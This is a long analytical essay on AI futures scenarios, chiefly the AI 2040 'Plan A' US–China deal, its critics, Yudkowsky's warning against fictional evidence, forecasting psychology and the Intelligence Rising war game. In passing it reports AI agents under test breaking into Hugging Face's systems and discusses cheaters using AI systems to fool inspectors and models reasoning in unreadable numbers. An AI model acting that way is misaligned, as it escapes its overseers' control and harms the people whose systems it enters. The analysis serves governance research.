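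China might also sign the deal and cheat. The authors think a secret project would probably fail, but a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog replies that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. China could then gain from the deal even if the project failed. That would make China more likely to sign and the United States less likely to.

Mowshowitz mainly answers that politics can change abruptly. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted months-long lockdowns or Trump's unemployment benefits. The pandemic showed that governments can take extraordinary measures in a crisis, but each could take them alone, without opening its most valuable industry to a rival.

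Friedman recommends starting with smaller steps: crisis hotlines, common tests for a few catastrophic abilities, access to some declared civilian data centres, and concessions that each side can withdraw. Plan A could be a distant endpoint. Its authors would presumably object that this is too slow if companies automate AI research by 2030, so the dispute again depends on how soon one expects superintelligence.

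### Would the deal hold?

Even if both countries signed, they would have disagreements. 1a3orn complained that Plan A describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's data centres, but not how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. Trade agreements have procedures for disputes, whereas Plan A's governments mostly bargain and threaten each other. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one.

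The most detailed criticism is Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, who had raised the problem with the team when he read a draft. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The deal restrains algorithms while the world keeps adding chips, reaching about a hundred times as many by 2033 and ten thousand times as many by 2040. The team estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson uses this estimate to argue that if the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks (365/5² days). In 2040 it would take about 14 hours (365/5⁴ days).

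Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a smaller figure, a threefold speed-up for each tenfold increase, which would lengthen the 2040 explosion to four or five days. It could take longer, because some experiments need a week no matter how many chips the researchers have. But even a month might be too short for governments to respond.

This is why the plan includes mutually assured compute destruction. America would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada, within easy reach of America. The chips would need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors would have to notice cheating very quickly, since an intelligence explosion could be over before they finished a search lasting several days, and the cheater might have millions of expert AI systems looking for ways to fool them.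 The other country would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheater could copy its work elsewhere or send troops to defend them.

Davidson worries most that a country would choose not to punish a cheat. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace under nuclear deterrence, but here it would stop a country from punishing the cheat, who could destroy that country's data centres in return. The country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. China has a further reason to hesitate. Under the deal it would have more than half as much computing power as America by 2040, but both countries keep their old chips in storage, and if they lost everything else, China would fall back to a tenth of America's computing power.

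The warning might also be unclear. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but as 1a3orn points out, governments would have to judge an intelligence explosion from the opinions of experts who often disagree. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without a human decision. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a false alarm more dangerous. If such a system had a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 3.6%, and a single false alarm could wreck the world economy.

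Kokotajlo calls compute destruction a fail-safe and says the plan could do without it, but at greater risk. He argues that if the deal broke down, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that built-in kill switches would let them destroy the compute without starting a world war. This is a fair defence of having the switches, but it doesn't show that anyone would use them in time, and without them the world would be stuck with the extra chips.

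Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. He admits that more efficient designs might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can follow, whereas researchers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable words. Better algorithms would also leak to secret projects. But a world that takes this route can add chips later, while one that builds the chips first would have to destroy enormously valuable property to change course. This seems a strong argument for at least starting with fewer chips, though fewer chips would also mean a smaller dividend to keep voters and other countries interested.

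He remains sympathetic to Plan A as a whole. Somebody who thinks a race would almost certainly kill everyone loses little by making it faster. But if the risk is only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion, a failed Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the opposite concern. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects people who work on alignment with AI systems to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the plan's best chance is to produce enough frightening evidence for leaders to switch to Plan S and stop.

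### The plan and the events of 2026

Plan A includes very little before the 2029 deal except modest laws and an election, so real events have already made its early chapters look uneventful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo complained to Lawfare in early August that OpenAI was releasing the details slowly, and said that under Plan A outside researchers would already be studying the whole incident. According to his interviewer, Kokotajlo had since then raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%.

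The team has also begun to fill the gap before 2029. Timewell (2026) reports that the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and a one-page summary of its policies in September, and that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The summary should help with officials who don't have time to read a long story.

On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange is due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

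The two governments are therefore talking about superintelligence more than two years earlier than they do in the story, which counts against critics who thought the subject too strange for a summit. But the accord is voluntary, whereas in Plan A Congress passes a law. The question about equilibrium applies to the accord, because a company that finds a serious fault just before a rival's launch can either delay its own product and lose customers or decide that its controls are good enough.

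The dialogue so far looks more like Friedman's hotlines than like Plan A's grand bargain. To reach that bargain, the two countries would have to start counting each other's chips, and most of the verification equipment they would need hasn't been built. In its own assessment, which Friedman cites, the team found that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either hadn't started or wasn't on track. Governments could fund that work now without agreeing on anything else.

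## What the imagined worlds assume and what can be inferred from them

Each of these five works gives the hardest decisions to unusually wise decision-makers. Banks gives them to machines, Yudkowsky to the Keepers, and the AI Futures Project to the American government. The table compares the worlds on this and five other points. The contest row covers *To Light*, *Core Central*, *Peace Through Prophecy* and *Computing Counsel*.

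| World | Who is wise by stipulation | What ends the race | Secret or open research | Who holds power | Where aligned AI comes from | What the author tries to derive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture | The Minds, and humans with almost no greed or bigotry | Nothing; Banks never describes a race | Hardly discussed | The Minds, though there are many of them | Earlier AIs design later ones; the first are unexplained | That life in space makes people free |
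| Dath ilan | The Keepers and a very able public | A world government halts the technology | Secret, apart from some general theory | Keepers and a few legislators on AI; cities and individuals on most other things | A hidden project that has not finished | How people who reason and coordinate well would govern themselves |
| FLI contest | Varies: inspectors, reformed governments, the first AGI or AI advisers | Usually a fright, such as a test result or a near-war | Mostly shared projects behind tight security | Ranges from one computer in Antarctica to individuals with advisers | A joint project in two worlds, mostly assumed in the others | How people reached the peaceful 2045 that the rules required |
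| AI Pathways | Developers who settle for tools, or communities that invest in defence | Largely unexplained | Partly open-source in the d/acc world | Widely spread, especially in d/acc | Tool AI reduces the need by limiting autonomy | How to get many of AGI's benefits without racing to build it |
| AI 2040 | The American government | A deal with China and mutual inspection | Open, except for model weights and customers' data | Dozens of companies in several countries | Years of work by closely guarded AI researchers | That China would sign, cheats would fail and the delay would make AI safe |

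The wise party is usually the one that could do the most harm. A malicious Mind could destroy the Orbital it runs, a corrupt Keeper could misdirect a whole civilisation, and a foolish American president could restart the race. Assuming that they are wise removes this danger before the story begins, although Yudkowsky at least has his people rehearse what to do if their guardians go wrong.

The explanations of how AI came to be aligned are the weakest part of the table. AI 2040 describes the alignment research in more detail than the others, but the year it succeeds is still an assumption.

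### Opposite answers to the same danger

Dath ilan hides its AI research from almost everyone, AI 2040 publishes almost all of it, and the d/acc world spreads technology so widely that no single group controls it. Yet their authors all fear that somebody will build superintelligence carelessly, and all worked out their worlds in some detail. A government deciding whether to publish dangerous research could therefore find a careful story supporting either choice.

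Different starting conditions explain part of this conflict. Dath ilan acted before the public had heard of AI, so publishing the research would have spread the idea. In AI 2040 everybody already knows about AI, and America and China each need to see what the other is doing, so secrecy would wreck the deal. Each institution suits its own world and would probably fail in the other. This is a strength of the method, because good policy often depends on the circumstances, and writing a story makes an author specify them.

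AI 2040 and d/acc can't be reconciled this way because both start from roughly the present world. They differ over how far to trust governments with inspections and how well defences would hold up against powerful AI. Neither story can settle either question, since each author decides how well things work in their own world.

Authors also tend to arrive at institutions they already liked. Banks, a socialist, imagined a civilisation without private property. Buterin, who co-founded a platform that runs without a central operator, wants to keep control widely distributed. They may have had good reasons for these views. But if an author built a world to suit an institution, the world adds little to the case for that institution.

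Suppose a skilled author can build a convincing world around a good institution nine times out of ten, and around a bad one eight times out of ten. If a reader thinks an institution is equally likely to be good or bad, reading a convincing story about it should raise the chance that it is good from 50% to only 53% (0.9/1.7). Learning that the author tried and failed should lower it to 33% (0.1/0.3). A failure is therefore stronger evidence than a success, but authors rarely publish their failures. The AI Futures Project's account of the contradictions in its own drafts is an exception.

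### Why an invented outcome is not evidence

Yudkowsky warned against learning from invented worlds seven years before he introduced dath ilan. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people's first response more than half the time was to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The essay's title is his name for this mistake. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he first used the phrase in a 2003 talk.

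The basic argument is that we can't learn how often something happens by sampling fiction, because writers choose the outcomes. A historian can estimate how often treaties fail by collecting real treaties and counting the failures, since nobody chose those outcomes to suit the historian. The same count in novels would measure how often novelists make treaties fail.

Some of storytellers' choices are predictable. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. This may be much more likely than a war in which heroes defeat the robots, but it would be dull to watch. Correcting for such habits wouldn't be enough, because a storyteller has to pick one version of events and can't express uncertainty. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the weapon a hero carries onto an alien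 ship is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%.

Hardly anybody believes that films are prophecies. People who had seen *The Terminator* didn't take shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But when someone proposes building a very clever AI, they cite the nuclear war that followed in the film as if it had really happened on another planet.

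Yudkowsky caught himself doing something similar. During a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has the most advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating a fictional character as a real person. He could only fairly say that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might not reflect what Vinge expected.

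An author's choice can be evidence of the author's opinion, which is useful if the author knows the subject. The evidence is stronger if the author would have written something different had they believed something different. Banks needed friendly machines for his novels whatever he thought about real ones, so the Minds' kindness is weak evidence even of his opinion. The AI Futures Project wasn't aiming for any particular ending in *AI 2027*, so that story is better evidence of what the team believes. Readers still need to look at the research to find out whether the team is right.

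Yudkowsky also thinks stories let people skip most of the work of thinking about the future. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. The plot of *The Matrix* is so specific that it might start at odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would raise the odds to one to four, and seven more would make the plot about 97% likely. Nearly all the effort therefore goes into finding a possibility that deserves attention, and someone who starts by asking whether AI will keep us in capsules has skipped that effort.

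The choice of story also limits the discussion that follows. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the films *2001* or *A.I.*, and he compares this to asking whether to cut disabled veterans' benefits or raise taxes on the rich. Foresight does something a little similar when it asks readers which of two worlds they would rather help bring about. But Yudkowsky thinks borrowed stories do even more damage by stopping people from using their own imaginations. FLI's contestants had to invent something, though several seem to have had the same novels in mind.

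### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

A story makes many claims, and it comes true only if all of them do. For any two claims,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term can't be greater than 1, so adding B never makes the whole more likely, and it makes the whole less likely unless B is certain to follow from A. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. A reader might find every step believable, but the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Psychologists have found that people often mistakenly judge a detailed story more likely than a plain one.

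This is a good reason not to believe a detailed story, but a weaker reason not to learn from it. Many details don't matter. If America put its data centres in Kazakhstan instead of Mongolia, AI 2040 would be wrong about the location, but the plan might work just as well. If only three of the ten steps are essential, the chance of success is 0.8³, or 51%. Different stories can also lead to the same ending. If five mutually exclusive stories share an ending and each has a chance of about 11%, the ending has a chance of about 54%.

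A vague proposal has the same problem. "America and China should cooperate on AI" is in a sense more likely to succeed than AI 2040, because it includes every possible way of cooperating. But each of those ways has its own steps, which somebody would have to carry out even if the proposal leaves them out.

### Marcus on the writing of *AI 2027*

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied the same rule to that forecast's darker ending. He supposed that it needs eight unlikely things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The chance of all eight happening is then 0.05⁸, or about four in 100 billion.

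That simplification greatly changes the result, because the steps in *AI 2027* depend on each other. A company that has built a much better AI researcher, for example, can use it to build the next one. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 0.4%, roughly a hundred million times Marcus's figure. If the first step happens, Marcus's figure stays below one in a billion, while the other rises to about 8%.

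One of the steps Marcus doubted was that AI agents would be doing much for AI research by the end of 2025. *Introducing Plan A*, by one of the forecast's co-authors, credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. The two claims differ slightly, but they are close enough that treating the later steps as independent of the earlier ones now looks like a mistake. Marcus also correctly points out that one late step delays everything after it, but the same events would still be alarming if they happened in 2032 instead of 2027.

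Marcus's complaint about the writing is stronger. He thinks the story relies on narrative technique rather than forecasting. *AI 2027* introduces five increasingly powerful systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, but he says it never really explains how anyone builds them. In the story, Agent-2 improves because data centres produce training data for it day and night. Marcus replies that such data has helped mostly in subjects like mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that nobody knows how to produce it for questions such as what would happen if India and Pakistan fought with drones.

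By the time Agent-3 appears, the story has moved to the White House, where the president has seen the system in a briefing and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent. Because important people in the story are worried about the system, readers accept that somebody has built it. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped Marcus spot these techniques. Marcus does find a decent argument in one of the forecast's appendices, but it supports only the claim that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027, and only one of the three forecasts in that appendix gave this even odds.

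In an interview with Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo answers the general charge that *AI 2027* is just science fiction, though he doesn't respond to Marcus in particular. He agrees that most fiction is dangerous to learn from, because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. He says his team first decided what it expected to happen, and Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. More than a hundred people commented on the draft. Kokotajlo also accepts that "the more claims you add on, the less likely it gets", and calls the chance of exactly this story extremely small.

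His answer addresses the suspicion that the team chose events for their drama, but not the effect on readers, who get the events and the engaging prose together. A reader who finds Agent-3 believable because of the president's briefing has learned nothing about how to build it. A sceptical reader could list the technical steps without the politics and see how many still look likely.

Kokotajlo's better defence is that writing these stories taught his team things it hadn't thought of. In one war game, players asked their superhuman AIs to design a reliable lie detector. If it worked, America and China could question each other's leaders every day about treaty violations, which would make a treaty much easier to agree on. The president could also test his own officials for loyalty, and in the game this led to a coup and a countercoup. The players came up with a possibility worth investigating,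 though the game is no evidence that such a machine is possible. Yudkowsky says finding a possibility worth investigating is most of the work, and engineers can investigate this one without relying on the game.

A single story gives a misleading picture of the future, and Kokotajlo hoped other people would write more. He and his colleagues planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*. About fifteen people entered, and he told Sun that most of the entries were very low quality.

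### Contradictions and counter-examples

Invented worlds can sometimes prove a point without being likely, and economists often use them this way. Robert Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) gives Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as an example. Arrow showed that no rule for combining individual rankings into a ranking for a whole society can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This can be read as proof that an accepted approach to measuring social welfare contradicted itself.

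Combining Foresight's two worlds might well produce a contradiction, because the combined world would need inspections but is meant to avoid a central inspector. A scene might show a company filling a warehouse with chips in a self-governing town and starting to train an agent. Its writer would have to decide whether inspectors can enter the warehouse without the town's permission, a question that a summary of the combined plan could leave open.

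The scene doesn't establish a contradiction in Arrow's sense, because it covers one town and he proved something about every possible rule. AI 2040 suggests a way out, since in it America and China inspect each other with no authority above them. Towns could do the same, but a thousand towns make 499,500 pairs, while two countries make only one, so the towns would probably end up appointing a common inspector. The scene is still useful because it shows a serious difficulty that the plan's supporters need to address.

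A counter-example can refute a claim that something is impossible. Sugden discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether racially segregated cities must result from official policy or strong prejudice. Schelling told readers to scatter pennies and dimes on a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty. Each coin represents a person, who is content if, say, at least a third of their neighbours are the same kind. Readers move each discontented person's coin to the nearest empty square where that person would be content, and repeat this until no coin needs to move. The board nearly always ends up sharply segregated, although everyone would be content in a mixed neighbourhood. Sugden tried it on a computer and got the same result.

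Yass's *To Light* tries to refute the claim that nobody could satisfy FLI's rules. One consistent world would be enough, but Yass's entry leaves gaps, such as how his equal shares would work. A world can seem consistent because its author has left out the part that wouldn't work. *To Light* probably does show that the rules aren't impossible to satisfy, but it doesn't answer critics, including fellow prizewinner Vassar, who called such a world very unlikely.

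### Sugden's credible worlds

Sugden thinks some invented worlds also give us reason to believe things about the real one. His other main example is George Akerlof's model of the market for used cars.

Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and 50% more to buyers. Owners know what their own cars are worth, but buyers know only the average for the cars on sale. At a price of $6,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer, so buyers refuse. If the price drops to $4,500, owners of cars worth more than that withdraw, and the average car on sale is worth only $3,375 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If owners didn't know the quality either,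 they would value the average car at $5,000 and buyers would value it at $7,500, so the two sides could agree on a price in between.

No real market is like this. Sugden considers it a separate world that Akerlof constructed, not a simplified real market. The University of Basel's course page *Introduction on Modeling* draws on Sugden and recommends such models for exploring possible futures, but it calls the model world a simplified description of ours, which Sugden denies. Removing complications from a real city, such as Norwich, could not produce Schelling's board.

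Sugden compares learning from such a world to learning about one real city from others. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit may reasonably expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. He sees no reason why an imagined city couldn't support the same kind of inference, provided the city could exist. He doesn't claim to have justified such inferences, but points out that nobody has fully justified inferences between real cities either. In a later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, he compared his account with two alternatives, using examples from biology and economics, and still thought it captured something important about how scientists work.

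This partly answers Yudkowsky. Schelling chose the rules but not the final arrangement of the coins, and anyone with a board can check where they end up. A novelist usually chooses both the rules and the outcome. Sugden's account therefore supports drawing conclusions from an invented world only where the author has derived them from that world's rules.

He judges such a world by how well its assumptions fit together and fit what we know about causes in the real world. Like a realistic novelist, a modeller may invent people, but those people shouldn't act out of character. He particularly distrusts a model that makes people extremely rational in one place and muddled in another for no clear reason, because the modeller seems to have chosen the assumptions to get a particular result.

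Dath ilan does well on the first test, since nearly everyone there reasons carefully and most of its institutions follow from that. It does worse on the second, because nobody has ever seen a population like it. The results for AI 2040 are nearly the reverse. Its companies, spies and foreign governments behave much as real ones do, but its American government is far wiser than usual, which looks like the mixture Sugden warns against.

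But the AI Futures Project has a reason for the mixture. It takes the policy as given and asks how everyone else would react, as an economist studying a carbon tax might, though it does call the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

A tax is one decision, but AI 2040 requires the American government to keep deciding well for eleven years. If a more ordinary government avoided a serious mistake in 90% of years, its chance of avoiding one throughout the period from 2029 to 2040 would be 0.9¹¹, or 31%. Economists often test a model by changing an assumption, and Sugden calls the result "robust" if it still holds. The prediction that the deal will last until 2040 doesn't look robust, since it depends so heavily on the government continuing to decide wisely.

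Other results in AI 2040 depend much less on who is president. How quickly a hidden project could advance depends mostly on its chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the guarded data centres would have such slow connections to the outside that copying an AI's weights over the network would take decades. If the weights took up 10 terabytes and copying them took thirty years, the connection could carry about 85,000 bits a second, or roughly 1,800 words of plain text. That is enough to send out research reports but far too little to serve millions of customers. The plan would therefore need different protection for the data centres the public uses, whether or not America's leaders were wise.

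Critics who reject all of AI 2040 because of one bad assumption overlook this difference. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) adapts a legal maxim that lets jurors disregard a witness who has lied about one important fact. He suggests that readers can treat an entire imagined future as absurd if a key premise is plainly absurd. He finds the economic argument in AI 2040 especially weak.

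The maxim is useful in court because a lie shows that the witness is dishonest, whereas an author can make an honest mistake. Even an absurd premise does harm only to the extent that the result depends on it. Schelling's model represents a city as a chessboard, but Sugden is fairly confident that the coins would also separate on a board of triangles or hexagons. If AI 2040 is badly wrong about economic growth, its enormous dividends disappear and voters lose much of their reason to support the deal, but inspectors could still count chips in an economy that grew by 3% a year.

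## What experiments say about imagining and playing out futures

Sugden's tests for an invented world take some effort to apply. In experiments, people often judge a story by how readily they can picture it, which is easier.

### When detail makes a story seem likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 Canadian undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who worried about discrimination as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable, but 85% chose it. When 60 other students had to pick the statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% made the same mistake. So did 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics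 courses.

The two psychologists then tested forecasts. At a congress on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that America and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although it could only lower the true probability. In a similar test, 245 students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned over 1,000 people, and 3.1% to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

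Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely the flood would be if the earthquake happened. That probability is fairly high, and it raises people's estimate of the chance that both events happen.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody knowingly ranked the longer story above the shorter one. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this also rules out the possibility that people took the short version to mean a suspension without an invasion. He then asks how many details readers' favourite futurists add to their predictions. The same question could be asked about dath ilan, his own imagined society.

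A kinder explanation of the Istanbul result is that the forecasters who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland. In that case, the others learned something useful from the longer version, and the mistake was that the 0.14% estimate was too low. Likewise, someone who raises her estimate of an American-Chinese deal after reading AI 2040 may have learned of a route she had overlooked, or she may have been swayed by the plot. She can at least check that her estimate for any deal is higher than her estimate for the one in the story.

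In a related habit, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a story that ends in it. This makes plans seem more likely to succeed than they are. A plan with ten steps, each with a 93% chance of success, works about half the time. A reader can easily picture the plan working, but may find each of the ten ways it could fail far-fetched, since none has more than a 7% chance. Tversky and Kahneman therefore recommend using scenarios to stimulate the imagination and to show that something is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

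Imagining several futures causes a different problem. In exercises that Philip Tetlock describes in *Expert Political Judgment*, experts worked through scenarios of political change and then gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Suppose an expert starts with 60%, 30% and 10% for three outcomes. After working through detailed stories about all three, she might say 65%, 45% and 25%, a total of 135%. Dividing each figure by 1.35 gives 48%, 33% and 19%. These add up to 100%, but the combined probability of the two less likely outcomes has risen from 40% to 52%, and rescaling can't show whether that increase is justified. Tetlock's result suggests that if the AI Futures Project wrote several scenarios, its readers would also need to make their probabilities add up to 100%.

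Tversky and Kahneman's subjects rated a sentence or two, whereas AI 2040 comes with long supplements, and its details give critics more chances to find mistakes. A reader who spends a weekend on it may end up more sceptical than one who reads a summary. These experiments can't settle whether that happens, though the Istanbul result is a reason to doubt that professional training protects people from being swayed by detail.

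### Does imagining a better society make people act?

Authors who mainly want to inspire people need their hopeful futures to make readers act. The sociologist Levitas argued in 1990 that an imagined ideal society can lead people to seek change, to criticise the society they have, or to escape into a daydream. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) tested all three effects.

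In their first experiment, 201 Americans answered questions about their own society. Three of the four groups first wrote about an ideal society of their own, and the fourth went straight to the questions. On a seven-point scale of willingness to act for social change, such as by volunteering, donating or talking to friends, the people who had imagined a utopia averaged 4.76 and the others 4.34. The utopia groups were also less satisfied with their society (2.61 against 3.18) and thought it less fair, but they were no more inclined to escape into fantasy. The effect on willingness to act was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the utopia groups would be more willing to act than a random member of the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the exercise had no effect.

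Writing about anything might have had this effect, so a second experiment had all 197 participants write. Some described an ordinary day or their present society. Others described a utopia, either alone or followed by their present society, and again became more willing to act and less satisfied. But those who described their present society first and the utopia second gave answers that did not differ from those of people who had imagined no utopia.

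If the order matters this much, backcasting might motivate people more than a history that starts today and works forwards, as AI 2040 does. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments read a long scenario or worked out steps between the present and the ideal.

The results also come from small samples. The researchers later calculated that each experiment had a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the size of the first result on willingness to act. If that is the true size, the chance of both experiments detecting it is about 31% (0.56²). The true effect may be larger, or the researchers may have been a little lucky. They also measured only intentions, straight after the writing task. It is easy to say that you would volunteer, and *Functions of Utopia* acknowledges that real action might follow only in some circumstances.

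Everyone in these experiments also imagined their own utopia, while a reader of the Culture novels gets Banks's. The content of the utopia seems to matter. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2020) presented people with one of two common types, a "Green" utopia or a "Sci-Fi" one. People associated the Green utopia with a range of other good qualities, such as warmth. Most imagined societies with advanced AI look more like the science-fiction type, so a result about utopias in general may not apply to them.

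The experiments also don't support the common complaint that there are too many dystopias, because they compared utopias only with neutral writing or no writing, never with dystopias. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* treats a dystopia as a worst case that people may strive to avoid, so a frightening story might motivate them just as well.

None of these studies tests AI worldbuilding itself. A fair trial would randomly assign people either to build a world under rules like those of the Future of Life Institute's contest or to spend the same time on an ordinary essay about AI policy. Months later, it would measure whether they had done something that takes effort, such as finishing a course or writing to a legislator. It would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The contest attracted 352 people, but they chose to enter, so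 any differences between them and everyone else would mostly reflect who enters contests. RAND's workshop was small and was not evaluated, so it can't provide this evidence either.

In a 2018 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, Young and Carpenter found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have changed their minds, or people who already feared armed machines may have been more interested in the films. The result may also be weak evidence about whether stories could win support for Plan A's inspections, because it is easier to make an armed robot memorable on film than a limit on computing power. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, notes that storytellers prefer to give AI a body because algorithms and computer networks are hard to show.

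### Playing the race instead of writing it

Avin's survey also concluded that good role-playing exercises were a promising way to explore the future, so he and others developed Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early paper on the game, is optimistic about the method, saying that role play has a good record in forecasting as well as education. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the game more modestly, as mainly a teaching game that can also be used to explore plausible futures.

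Players form four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn represents about two years. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies, such as a safety treaty or a blockade of Taiwan, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams choose without knowing what the others are doing and can keep some of their choices secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, using dice where the result is uncertain.

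Teams race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that builds it rolls to determine whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 70% if one team deployed, but only 34% (0.7³) if three did.

The facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its AI the choice of waiting. No team chose to wait out of concern for safety, even though at least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI development or governance, or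 were training to.

Few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with plenty of research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from finishing. After American elections, a new president also often abandoned the previous one's agreements.

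The games that went well nearly always involved coordination. A pause before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators concede that such caution may be less realistic. They think the best chance comes from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and signing a treaty with strong verification. This is close to Plan A, but in their experience players rarely achieve it.

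An advantage of playing out a future over writing one is that different people decide what each side does. In the written scenario AI 2040, the same six people decide what America proposes and how China answers. In the game Intelligence Rising, a president who wants a treaty has to persuade another player who is trying to win. No one in the game is assumed to be wise, so if the players agree to pause, they show that people with conflicting goals can sometimes choose to.

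But the designers wrote the rules, and they arranged the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. That makes the race close to an assumption. The refusal to wait is more of a finding, since the rules allowed waiting. The cheating is somewhere in between. Asking a team in secret whether it wants to break a treaty draws attention to the option, and a team that cheats near the end of the game won't face its victims for long. If cheating gains a team three points immediately and loses it one on every later turn, the team comes out behind with five turns left but ahead with two. Real governments usually expect to go on dealing with each other, though one about to build a superintelligence might think it was on the last turn.

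The evidence is also fairly weak, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then wrote up their impressions, which they had discussed with each other for years. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper mostly uses phrases like "quite a few games" instead of counts. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. They tended to play the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, which shows only how such people imagine China would behave.

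The game seems to have changed the facilitators' views. They became much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They may have learned something about how people behave under pressure. But they had built the world they were watching, so they risked Yudkowsky's fallacy of learning from fictional evidence. The facilitators believe players' opinions also changed considerably, and were preparing a separate evaluation with surveys and interviews to check.

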